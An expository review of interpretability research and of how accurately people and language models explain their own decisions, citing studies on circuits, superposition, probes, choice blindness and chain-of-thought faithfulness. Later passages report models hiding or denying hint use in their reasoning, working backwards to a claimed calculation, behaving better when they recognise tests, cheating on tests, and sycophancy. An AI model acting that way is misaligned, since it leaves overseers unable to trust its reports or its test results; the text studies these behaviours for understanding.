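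Anyone who knows the procedure can say why the network answered 2 rather than 3, and can predict its answers to sums that were not in its training data. This is an explanation at Marr's level of procedures, and few networks have been explained as completely. It was possible partly because the task has a compact mathematical solution that the researchers could recognise in the weights, and nobody knows whether assessing loan applications has such a solution.

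### Different procedures for the same task

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found networks that learn the same sums but compute them differently. These networks also place the numbers around a circle, but then average the two points instead of adding their angles. For 5 and 9, the average is the point (−0.43, −0.25), which lies 0.5 from the centre at 210 degrees. Doubling 210 degrees gives 420, which is 60 after removing a full turn, so the answer is again 2.

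Other pairs of numbers that add up to 2 on the clock show why the doubling works:

| Numbers | Their positions | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 30° and 30° | 30° | 1 |
| 12 and 2 | 0° and 60° | 30° | 0.87 |
| 11 and 3 | 330° and 90° | 30° | 0.5 |
| 5 and 9 | 150° and 270° | 210° | 0.5 |
| 4 and 10 | 120° and 300° | none | 0 |

Every midpoint lies on one line through the centre, and doubling either direction along that line gives 60 degrees. Each possible answer has its own line, and the lines divide the circle like cuts in a pizza. But 4 and 10 are on opposite sides of the clock, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. A network that uses this procedure needs several circles, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are not opposite on another.

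Zhong and colleagues could tell whether a network was averaging or adding angles, because only averaging should make it favour the right answer less strongly when the two numbers are nearly opposite on its circles. They also varied how strongly a network could use attention, which lets its processing of one number depend on the other. As they increased attention's strength, networks switched abruptly from averaging to adding angles. Some networks ran several versions of these procedures at once.

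These networks can give the same answers for different reasons, so testing their accuracy won't show which explanation fits which network. People differ in this way too. One child works out 5 + 9 by counting on her fingers and another by adding 10 and taking away 1, and a teacher may notice the difference only from the kinds of sums each finds hard.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) looked for a way to tell whether two networks use the same procedure without first working out what that procedure is. Their test task was checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for this, four that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were more than 96% accurate.

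Their method alters parts of a network that don't matter to the task, then tests whether the altered copy is still more similar to its original than to the other network. A score near 1 means the comparison cannot distinguish the two networks. Networks with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43 when compared with one another, but only 0.01 when compared with the networks that count.

Sun and Toneva also tested two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Both families can complete the sentence with "Mary", but earlier researchers had found that they use different circuits. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If the method works more widely, researchers could explain a small model and then check whether the explanation also applies to a larger one.

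### Tracing a language model's answer

Sums and lists have known solutions, but most of what a language model does has no textbook procedure. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on tracing how a model produces a single answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) introduced the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others as the model produced the answer.

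The researchers first train a substitute for part of the model. It replaces the ordinary units with a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and learns to reproduce the units' output. For a given prompt, the researchers correct the substitute's errors so that its output matches the model's exactly, and they hold the attention patterns fixed. They can then calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. They draw these connections as a graph, discarding the weak ones and grouping features with similar meanings. Finally, they strengthen or suppress the features in the original model to check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

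Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". A weaker path ran directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Like the swap tests in causal abstraction, this result supports a contrastive explanation, that the model said "Austin" rather than "Sacramento" because it had represented the state as Texas.

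Lindsey and colleagues judged the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said that even these captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Reading the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a person hours. In tests on a smaller model, the features without the correction gave the same next token as the original model only about half the time, which means that much of the computation lay outside anything the researchers could name.

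Because the method held attention fixed, the graph could show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why the model had attended to "Dallas" rather than to another word. In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues extended the method in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* to show which pairs of features led an attention head to connect two tokens.

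Arora, Wu and colleagues questioned whether a substitute is needed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2025), they traced answers through a model's ordinary units and found that this could give circuits about as small as those made of specially trained features. On questions like the one about Dallas, small groups of units performed the step from city to state, and changing those units changed the answer. The result reopened the question of whether single units are a sensible level for explaining a network, which many researchers had considered settled.

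### Units that respond to several things

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reported in *Zoom In* (2020) that one unit in Google's image network InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such units polysemantic, which means "having several meanings". Elhage and colleagues observed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that it would be very convenient if each unit in an image network responded to one thing, such as the colour red or a dog's snout.

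According to the superposition hypothesis, single units respond to several unrelated concepts because the network has more concepts to represent than units. As *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains, a network with 1,000 units could represent at most 1,000 concepts if each unit stood for only one. It can represent more if each concept is a pattern across several units.

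Suppose a network uses two units to represent five concepts: cat, car, cup, tree and boat. The two units' values are the coordinates of a point, and each concept has a direction, 72 degrees from the next. The network counts a concept as present if the point lies more than 0.4 along that concept's direction.

| In the picture | Cat (0°) | Car (72°) | Cup (144°) | Tree (216°) | Boat (288°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
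| A cat | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A cat and a cup | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The network gets the right result when the picture contains only a cat, but when there is also a cup, it misses both and detects a car that isn't there. Superposition therefore works well only if the concepts seldom occur together. It often works well in language models, because most things that a model has to represent are absent from any given sentence. Each unit in the picture example responds to several unrelated concepts, and the concepts can be identified only from both units together.

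If this hypothesis is right, researchers should look for directions rather than units. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a sparse autoencoder to break 512 units of a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. Such features are often easier to interpret than the units, but they have been less useful than researchers hoped. *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of annotated song lyrics about the field, cites a benchmark called AxBench, on which even simple methods did better than sparse autoencoders.

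Evidence about single units is mixed too. Hu and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which a unit's preference for particular images poorly predicted its importance for the task, and a 2020 study in which researchers changed a network's behaviour by manipulating units they could interpret.

### The claim that most units have one main job

Nick Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In*, now thinks he and his colleagues misread the evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that the cat-and-car unit responds to a pointed V shape, which a cat's face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the unit also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes push its value in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times reports that it also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's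 shell.

He calls the general process recursive generalisation. A unit starts with one pattern and picks up related ones during training. One unit in a language model responds to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". The last has little in common with the first, but each step is easy to follow.

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open model, Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of a unit's activity as separate "neuron poles". He estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main job and about 7% have two related ones, with 2% to 4% unexplained. A unit could still have two unrelated jobs, one on each side, so the 90% figure does not apply to whole units.

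The V shape explains the unit better than "cats and cars" in one respect, because it predicts how the unit will respond to things that nobody had in mind when they proposed it. It doesn't show that the network can ignore the difference between cats and cars. A 30 October revision of the essay said that the unit still detects both, and that the V is the feature they share, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that he saw the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours with the model. An expert who recognizes a pattern that quickly can be right, but can also come up with a plausible, false reading just as fast.

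Much depends on how loosely researchers may define a single meaning. Neel Nanda thinks the essay defines it too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The "iy" unit shows the problem. If a chain of small steps is enough to connect two meanings, very few units could fail to count as having a single meaning. Such an explanation is too easy to vary by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard. Sampling error adds only about four percentage points of uncertainty to Cammarata's estimate for GPT-2 XL, while a stricter definition might change the estimate by much more.

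In *I Can See Everything*, the commentator thezvi warns against reading the results as a jump from 1.7% of units in 2023 to 90% now. The two figures come from different models, and only the 90% figure counts poles. Cammarata has an interest in networks being readable, because his employer sells interpretability research and was worth $1.25 billion in February, but he is also revising his own published work. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and its technical companion paper had not appeared when IBTimes UK reported on it.

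Even if he is right, a list of what the units mean would be more like a dictionary than an explanation of how a network uses them. Someone would still have to trace how the units act in combination, so Nanda's worry about this would remain.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal appeared to track the pictures. The analysis tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold, about one in 20 tests looks significant by chance alone, so a large enough search will almost certainly produce false positives.

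*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that the same thing can happen with networks. Researchers used a version of BERT, an early language model, with all its weights set at random, so it had learned nothing about language. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, searched its activity for signs of whether each was positive or negative, and found correlations that appeared significant. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes this kind of error.

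Probes raise a harder problem. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activity. If the probe beats guessing, researchers often take that as evidence that the network has learned the property. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* instead compares the trained network with 100 copies whose weights are all or mostly random. The result counts as significant only if probes do as well on hardly any of the copies.

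| What the probe looked for | Trained network compared with guessing | Trained network compared with random copies |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a review was positive | Every layer much better | No layer reliably better |
| A word's part of speech | Better | Only the middle layers reliably better |
| The location of a named place | Much better | Reliably better in the final layers |

The random copies do well because much of the information is already in the input. The word "wonderful" suggests a positive review on its own, and layers with random weights can pass that information on. A successful probe may therefore reflect information in the words rather than anything the network has learned to do with them. The result for places is more encouraging because it suggests that the trained model improves on the geographical information in the names, although it doesn't show that the model uses the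 improved version when it answers.

Sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and swap tests with very flexible translation rules have also produced plausible explanations of random networks. Comparison with random copies is therefore useful for checking these methods as well as probes, and it often takes little compute. This is another advantage over neuroscience, where nobody can build a second brain with the same anatomy and random connections.

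### Many explanations of one network

An explanation that passes this test may have rivals that pass it equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched for every such explanation in networks small enough to make this possible. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One procedure for computing this checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether the first is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse.

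Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits by removing parts of the network and checking whether the rest still gave every answer correctly. They found 85 such circuits. They then asked what logical step each unit in a circuit could stand for, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total. They also tried the reverse, starting with two candidate procedures and looking for units that matched their steps under the swap test. Both procedures fitted the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to it.

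The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the size of each hidden layer increased from two units to five. None of the networks had only one interpretation. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

These networks had far more capacity than their tasks required, which probably increased the number of explanations found. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute several logical functions at once, the number fell, at least up to four functions. A language model uses its units for a vast number of tasks, so there may be fewer rival explanations for each task. But nobody has shown this, and the search needed to find out is impossible at that scale.

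*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple case in which a better experiment removes the ambiguity. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, into units A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Removing B changes nothing, so a researcher might conclude that A produces the output. A researcher who removed A instead might conclude that B does. Both explanations are equally simple, so neither can be preferred for its simplicity.

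But suppose the researcher gives the network an input of 0 and sets A to 1. The network outputs 1, whereas the account that mentions only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead refutes the account that mentions only A in the same way, so only the account that includes both units fits the results. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which changes will distinguish between the explanations.

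How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Any of the rival accounts is enough to predict the network's ordinary outputs. An engineer who wants to stop a behaviour by disabling the part responsible needs to know about both A and B, because disabling only one would not stop it. An applicant such as C may not need to know about either, because "your debts were too large" can be true whichever units did the subtraction.

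### Whether to aim for full reverse-engineering

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should stop trying to reduce large networks to their mechanisms. They say years of effort have produced little of practical use, and they doubt that anyone can compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They would instead work from the top down, finding patterns across many units that correlate with something like honesty and using them to monitor or steer a model. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, known as representation engineering.

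Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern neural networks, also doubts that anyone will ever fully interpret them. In October 2024 he said he hoped instead for systems whose process for reaching an answer could be broken into interpretable parts, according to Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender*.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion from its own results. In March 2025 it reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests, and said it would give the autoencoders less priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published that December, proposes choosing a concrete safety problem, trying the simplest method first and measuring whether it works.

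Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to that recognition and found that the model then behaved somewhat worse in some tests. This suggested that its original results had partly depended on recognising the tests. The researchers could learn this without a complete account of the model.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares this practical outlook but adds that practical research needs the same comparisons as any other kind, because a method can look useful on a benchmark by luck, or because a random network would do just as well. Researchers who want to find the one true procedure need these comparisons even more, since they must also show that the evidence rules out rival procedures.

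Companies that sell interpretability take a more hopeful view. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* cites an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage impulsive actions, problems that OpenAI's pre-release tests missed. The case shows that testing from outside can miss serious problems, but not that examining the model's internals would have caught this one.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied to Nanda's team in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued that understanding why a model behaves well is a better way to predict what it will do in new situations than relying on a method that merely works on today's problems. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), he and his colleagues had also tried to make networks easier to explain by training small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero,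 so that each unit had only a few connections.

One of these models had to close quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers traced this ability to a few parts of the model. Early units detected the opening quotation mark and whether it was single or double, and an attention head later copied that information to the place where the text ended. The model could still do the task after the researchers removed everything else, but it failed when they removed these parts.

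Such models cost much more to train and run than ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had not found a way to make them large while keeping them readable. Their experiment still gives developers an option that doesn't exist for brains. If a network is too tangled to explain, they can try to train another that does the same job more simply.

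## How accurately people and language models explain their own decisions

Anyone can ask a network why it gave an answer without the specialists, computing time and access to its weights needed to look inside it. Altman said people do the same with one another. Psychologists and AI researchers have tested the answers in much the same way. They arrange for something to influence a decision, ask for the reason, and check whether the answer mentions that influence.

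### Influences that explanations leave out

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, describes the best-known test of whether people can explain their own choices. Under the guise of a consumer survey, the two showed 52 passers-by four pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the interviewer asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. Most people cited a quality of the stockings, such as the knit or sheerness, according to the psychologists' second report on the study, in 1978. When the interviewer suggested that position had influenced their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

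The stockings were identical, but one pair may have seemed finer because of where it lay, and a shopper may have chosen it because it seemed finer. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues along these lines that the study has misled people about introspection. It says researchers confused the decision process with its causes, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. On this view, a shopper could correctly report that she compared the stockings and liked the feel of one, without knowing why she liked it.

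The defence is fair to the shopper, but it wouldn't satisfy everyone who asks for an explanation. If the loan officer's dislike of C's street makes C's debts look worse to her than they are, she can truthfully say that the debts worried her. C would still want to know about the street, because the bank might have approved the loan if C had lived elsewhere.

Nisbett and Wilson found the position effect by accident, during a failed attempt to influence shoppers with smells. It isn't a general rule. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists later studies in which people favoured the middle item instead, when choosing among items such as highlighter pens and chewing gum.

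The 1977 paper's less famous experiments give a better idea of where the false explanations come from. In one, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", then named examples of various things, including a detergent. Across eight such cues, the word pairs doubled the frequency of related answers, such as the brand Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the word pairs, but when asked to explain their answers, they said things like "Tide is the best-known detergent".

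People also reported being influenced by things that had no effect. In one study, 152 students read a distressing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some with a description of a baby's messy crib and others without it. The description made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost exactly the effect that the others reported. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own reactions with the same everyday theories they would apply to anyone else.

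These studies can't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also conceded that some shoppers may have denied that position affected their choice to avoid looking silly.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tried a similar experiment on two language models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with worked examples, and reordered the options in the examples so that the right answer was always in the same place. The models then often chose the option in that place for a new question, even when it was wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that accuracy fell by as much as 36%, while the models' written reasoning defended the wrong answers. Turpin's group read 426 explanations that supported such answers, and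 only one mentioned the pattern.

Those models wrote out steps only because they were prompted to, whereas newer "reasoning models" do so before every answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, probably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether it acknowledged the hint's influence in its chain of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

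Other groups have reported higher figures for DeepSeek-R1 than Chen's 39%. James Chua and Owain Evans, in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models do. Barez and colleagues cite Chua and Evans's figures as 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't have the extra training. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and attributes the difference from Chen's figure to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a looser definition of acknowledging a hint.

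Results for one model range from 39% to 74.8%, so no single number measures its honesty about hints. Even at the highest rate, the model did not acknowledge the hint in about one in four of the answers it influenced. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites work in which reasoning models even denied, in their chains of thought, that a question contained a hint they were using, much as the shoppers denied the effect of position.

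*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes nearly the same point about the hint test as the shoppers' defender, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to recheck a calculation and find a real mistake. A chain that gave the corrected calculation without the hint would be incomplete, but everything in it could be true. Barez and colleagues accept that the test may exaggerate unfaithfulness, though they consider any notable degree of it dangerous. In Chen's study, the chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't seem to explain the omissions. And an explanation of why the model answered C rather than B needs to mention the hint, because without it the model would have answered B.

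### Invented accounts

The shoppers were explaining choices they had made, but in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues also asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, they then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On three of the 15, they used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

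People noticed the switch immediately on about 13% of these trials. Including trials where people later said they had suspected something, the total was no more than 26%. On the other trials, people explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected, and they were about as confident and specific as when they explained their real choices. A few mentioned details, such as earrings, that the face they had actually chosen didn't have. Psychologists call this effect choice blindness.

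*People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables* notes that later experiments found the same effect in economic, political and moral choices. The paper links confident confabulation to decisions that were weakly supported. That seems a likely reason for the result with the faces, since a person who hardly preferred either face has little to remember. The experiment also misled people by showing them the wrong photograph as their own choice. The results show how easily people produce convincing reasons on demand, but the reasons they gave for their real choices may have been mostly right.

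In another case, the experimenters knew exactly which information was missing from the person's explanation. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described one such patient, P.S., in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). They showed a chicken's claw to the left half of his brain, which produces speech, and a snowy scene to the right half, which controls the left hand. When they asked him to point to related pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

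The shovel matched the snow, but the half of his brain that spoke had not seen the snow, so it made up a sensible explanation from the information it had. Gazzaniga later argued that a system in the left half, which he called the interpreter, does this all the time in everyone. His patients are good evidence that people can give fluent explanations without access to the cause. They are weaker evidence about people with intact brains, because surgery had cut the route by which the right information would normally have reached the speaking half.

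The closest case in a language model comes from the Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Austin. They also asked it to add 36 and 59. Their attribution graph showed two sets of features working in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, while the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got this answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

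The researchers suggested that the model had learned to do sums separately from learning to explain them. It learned to explain them from text in which people describe carrying, and it learned to do them by whatever calculation made its predictions more accurate. So its explanation is a good account of how a person adds, but the model adds another way. A model's descriptions of arithmetic may still be accurate in other cases. If a model writes out a long sum digit by digit before answering, it may well use what it has written.

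### The same measure for people and models

All these experiments were designed to find failures, so they provide little evidence about how accurate explanations usually are. To measure accuracy, researchers need to study decisions with several influences and score how closely the reported influences match the real ones. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) did this with people in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*.

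In the first study, 300 Americans recruited online each made 100 choices between two homes to rent, which differed in nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The participants then rated how much weight they thought they had given each attribute. The researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices.

To see how this is possible, suppose someone gives ceiling height a weight of 60 and floor area a weight of −30, which means she likes small homes. Each attribute runs from 0 to 1. Home A scores 0.8 for height and 0.9 for area, and home B scores 0.5 and 0.1:

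value of A = (60 × 0.8) − (30 × 0.9) = 21

value of B = (60 × 0.5) − (30 × 0.1) = 27

She picks B despite its lower ceilings. Many different weights are consistent with one choice, but a hundred varied choices rule most of them out. A statistical program then finds the weights that best fit all the choices.

Similar studies in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everybody adds up all the attributes, as in the example. Morris and colleagues also allowed for simpler ways of choosing, such as looking only at the attribute a person cares about most. Only 40% of their participants added up all the attributes, so the older studies probably made people look less accurate than they were, by comparing correct reports with the wrong model of how they chose.

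Accuracy was measured by the correlation between the reported and inferred weights. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no such relation. The average was 0.80 in the first study and 0.86 in a second, which gave each person a different set of homes. It was 0.57 in a third, in which people chose between real films and had to watch a trailer for one of their choices. Around half the participants in the two studies of homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82.

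Before seeing the results, 147 decision scientists predicted an average of 0.44 for the homes. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior faculty were furthest off, at 0.32, possibly because they had known Nisbett and Wilson's conclusions the longest.

Accurate reports don't prove introspection, because people might have inferred their weights from the choices they remembered making. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to a stranger and paid the stranger for guessing the weights correctly. The strangers' average correlations were lower than the participants' own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People therefore seem to know something about their choices that an observer can't learn from seeing those choices. Some of this private knowledge could come from something other than introspection, such as a theory about one's own tastes.

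People were less accurate at reporting how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified their whole method correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as insightful did no better. Participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, while Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did not, which may partly explain why the two sets of results differ.

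Morris then worked with Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, on a version for the language models GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was always buying a flat. Every character had five weights, which a computer picked at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The experiment then went as follows:

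1. The researchers trained each model on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all. The weights themselves never appeared in the training data.
2. They had the model make 50 new choices for each character and inferred the weights it was now using. These correlated with the original random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model, so the training had mostly worked.
3. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighing each attribute for that character. It couldn't see any of its choices while it answered.
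4. They compared the reported weights with the ones inferred in step 2.

The researchers then trained the models further on correct reports of the weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested the models on new characters for whom the models had received no preferences, so that the models used whatever weights they already had.

| Model and kind of preference | Correlation before training in reporting | After |
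|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, preferences from training | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o mini, preferences from training | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, its existing preferences | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o mini, its existing preferences | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Common sense can't explain the results in the first two rows, because the weights were random. The original models, which hadn't learned the characters' preferences, had correlations of 0.10 and −0.01 on the same questions. The last two rows are less clear, because a model's existing preferences for a character probably resemble common opinion, so it could get some of them right by reporting what most people would want.

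Plunkett and colleagues conclude that the trained models were about as accurate as people. They give the highest known human correlation as about 0.80, although the second study of homes reached 0.86. The comparison is also rough, because the human figures average separate correlations for each person, while the model figures pool 500 weights from 100 characters. When Morris and colleagues analysed all their participants' weights together, the strength of the relationship was 0.65, 0.74 and 0.52 in the three studies. On that basis, the models after training are about as accurate as people in the best of the three studies, and the models before training are close to people choosing films.

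Other differences are that the models were reporting on choices for fictional characters, and that they needed thousands of examples to acquire the preferences and more to report them well. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspected. Training a model to choose as Macbeth would may, as a side effect, have made it describe Macbeth's preferences correctly without using any information about its own internal processes. Still, these results go against the idea that a model's account of its own decisions can only repeat explanations learned from people.

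### Whether models have access to their own states

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues tried to separate real access from lucky or well-informed guessing. They trained each model to predict a property of its own answer to a question, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option, without giving the answer. For comparison, as Morris's study used strangers, they trained other models to predict the same property from examples of the first model's behaviour. Each model predicted itself better than the others did, but the advantage disappeared on more complex tasks.

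As Plunkett and colleagues point out, a model could do this by silently working out its answer and then reading off the property. That would be a kind of self-knowledge, but it wouldn't include why the model gave the answer. They consider a 2025 study by Jan Betley and colleagues a step closer to that. Betley's team trained models on examples of risky choices, and the models then described themselves as inclined to take risks, although the training examples contained no such description.

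Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested access more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). To find the pattern of activity that a concept produces in a model, he recorded the model's activity for a prompt about the concept and subtracted its typical activity for other prompts. Then, in a conversation unrelated to the concept, he told the model that he might inject a "thought", added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed one. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly about 20% of the time. It almost never reported one in control runs without an injection.

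In the successful runs, the model reported that an injected pattern was present before it had written anything related to the concept, so it couldn't have inferred this from its own text. This is strong evidence that the model has some access to its internal states. But it failed four times out of five even with the best settings, and an injected pattern is unlike anything that happens in normal use. A model that can sometimes detect such a pattern may still be unable to identify which part of a loan application decided its recommendation.

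Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually said the word was an accident. When he had also injected the pattern for bread into the model's activity before that point, the model was more likely to say it had intended the word, and it made up a reason. The model was apparently checking the word against a record of its earlier activity, which the injection had altered. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues studied a related question, which internal states a model can put into words.

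### Whether a chain of thought explains the answer

People and models usually give their reasons after deciding, but a reasoning model writes its chain of thought first and then uses the text as input for its answer. The model may need the chain to reach the answer, or it may get the answer some other way and write reasoning to match, like a student who copies a neighbour's exam answer and then fills in the working.

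Barez and colleagues set four conditions for treating a model's chain of thought as a faithful explanation. Replacing any step with its opposite must make a difference, the conclusion must depend on the steps, and the chain must include all the important causes. The reasoning should also be sound, although they relax this condition because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

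A language model's written chain of thought can fall short as an explanation of how it reached its answer. In one example, a model is finding the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose two short sides are 5 and 12. It wrongly calculates the third side as 16, but later adds the correct length, 13, and gets the correct total of 30. It never explains where the 13 came from. Following the written steps would have given 33, so some of the work must have happened outside them. In another example, researchers delete the step "12 × 12 = 144", and the model still answers that the square root of 144 is 12.

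In a third example, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a trigonometry problem that it couldn't work out, along with a hint that the answer was 4. The final step was to multiply a cosine by 5. The model wrote that it had calculated the cosine as 0.8, which gives 4, but the researchers' attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to get 0.8.

Barez and colleagues suggest two general reasons why a language model's explanation of its own decision may be inaccurate. A model does many calculations at once, while a text can present only one line of thought at a time. Models also often have several routes to the same answer, so the written route may not be necessary to reach it. Both suggestions rest largely on experiments with smaller models.

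If a task has too many steps for a model to complete without writing anything down, the model has to use the text it writes, so its chain of thought will contain at least part of its real reasoning. Barez and colleagues accept this and say that researchers should judge chains of thought task by task. They add that a model can benefit from writing text without using its meaning. In some experiments, models solved more problems when they could write meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, apparently because the additional tokens let them do more computation.

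The title of their paper claims more than the paper argues. The paper argues that a chain of thought isn't enough without a further test, and they worry that people skip the test. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and it labeled 21.7% as relying on the text as an account of what the model was really doing. It labeled 14 of 35 papers on medicine the same way.

An incomplete chain of thought can still contain useful information. A developer needs only one sentence about cheating to catch a model cheating on a test, and models have often written such a sentence. This method works only while the text remains readable and informative, and OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

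### Similar errors with different causes

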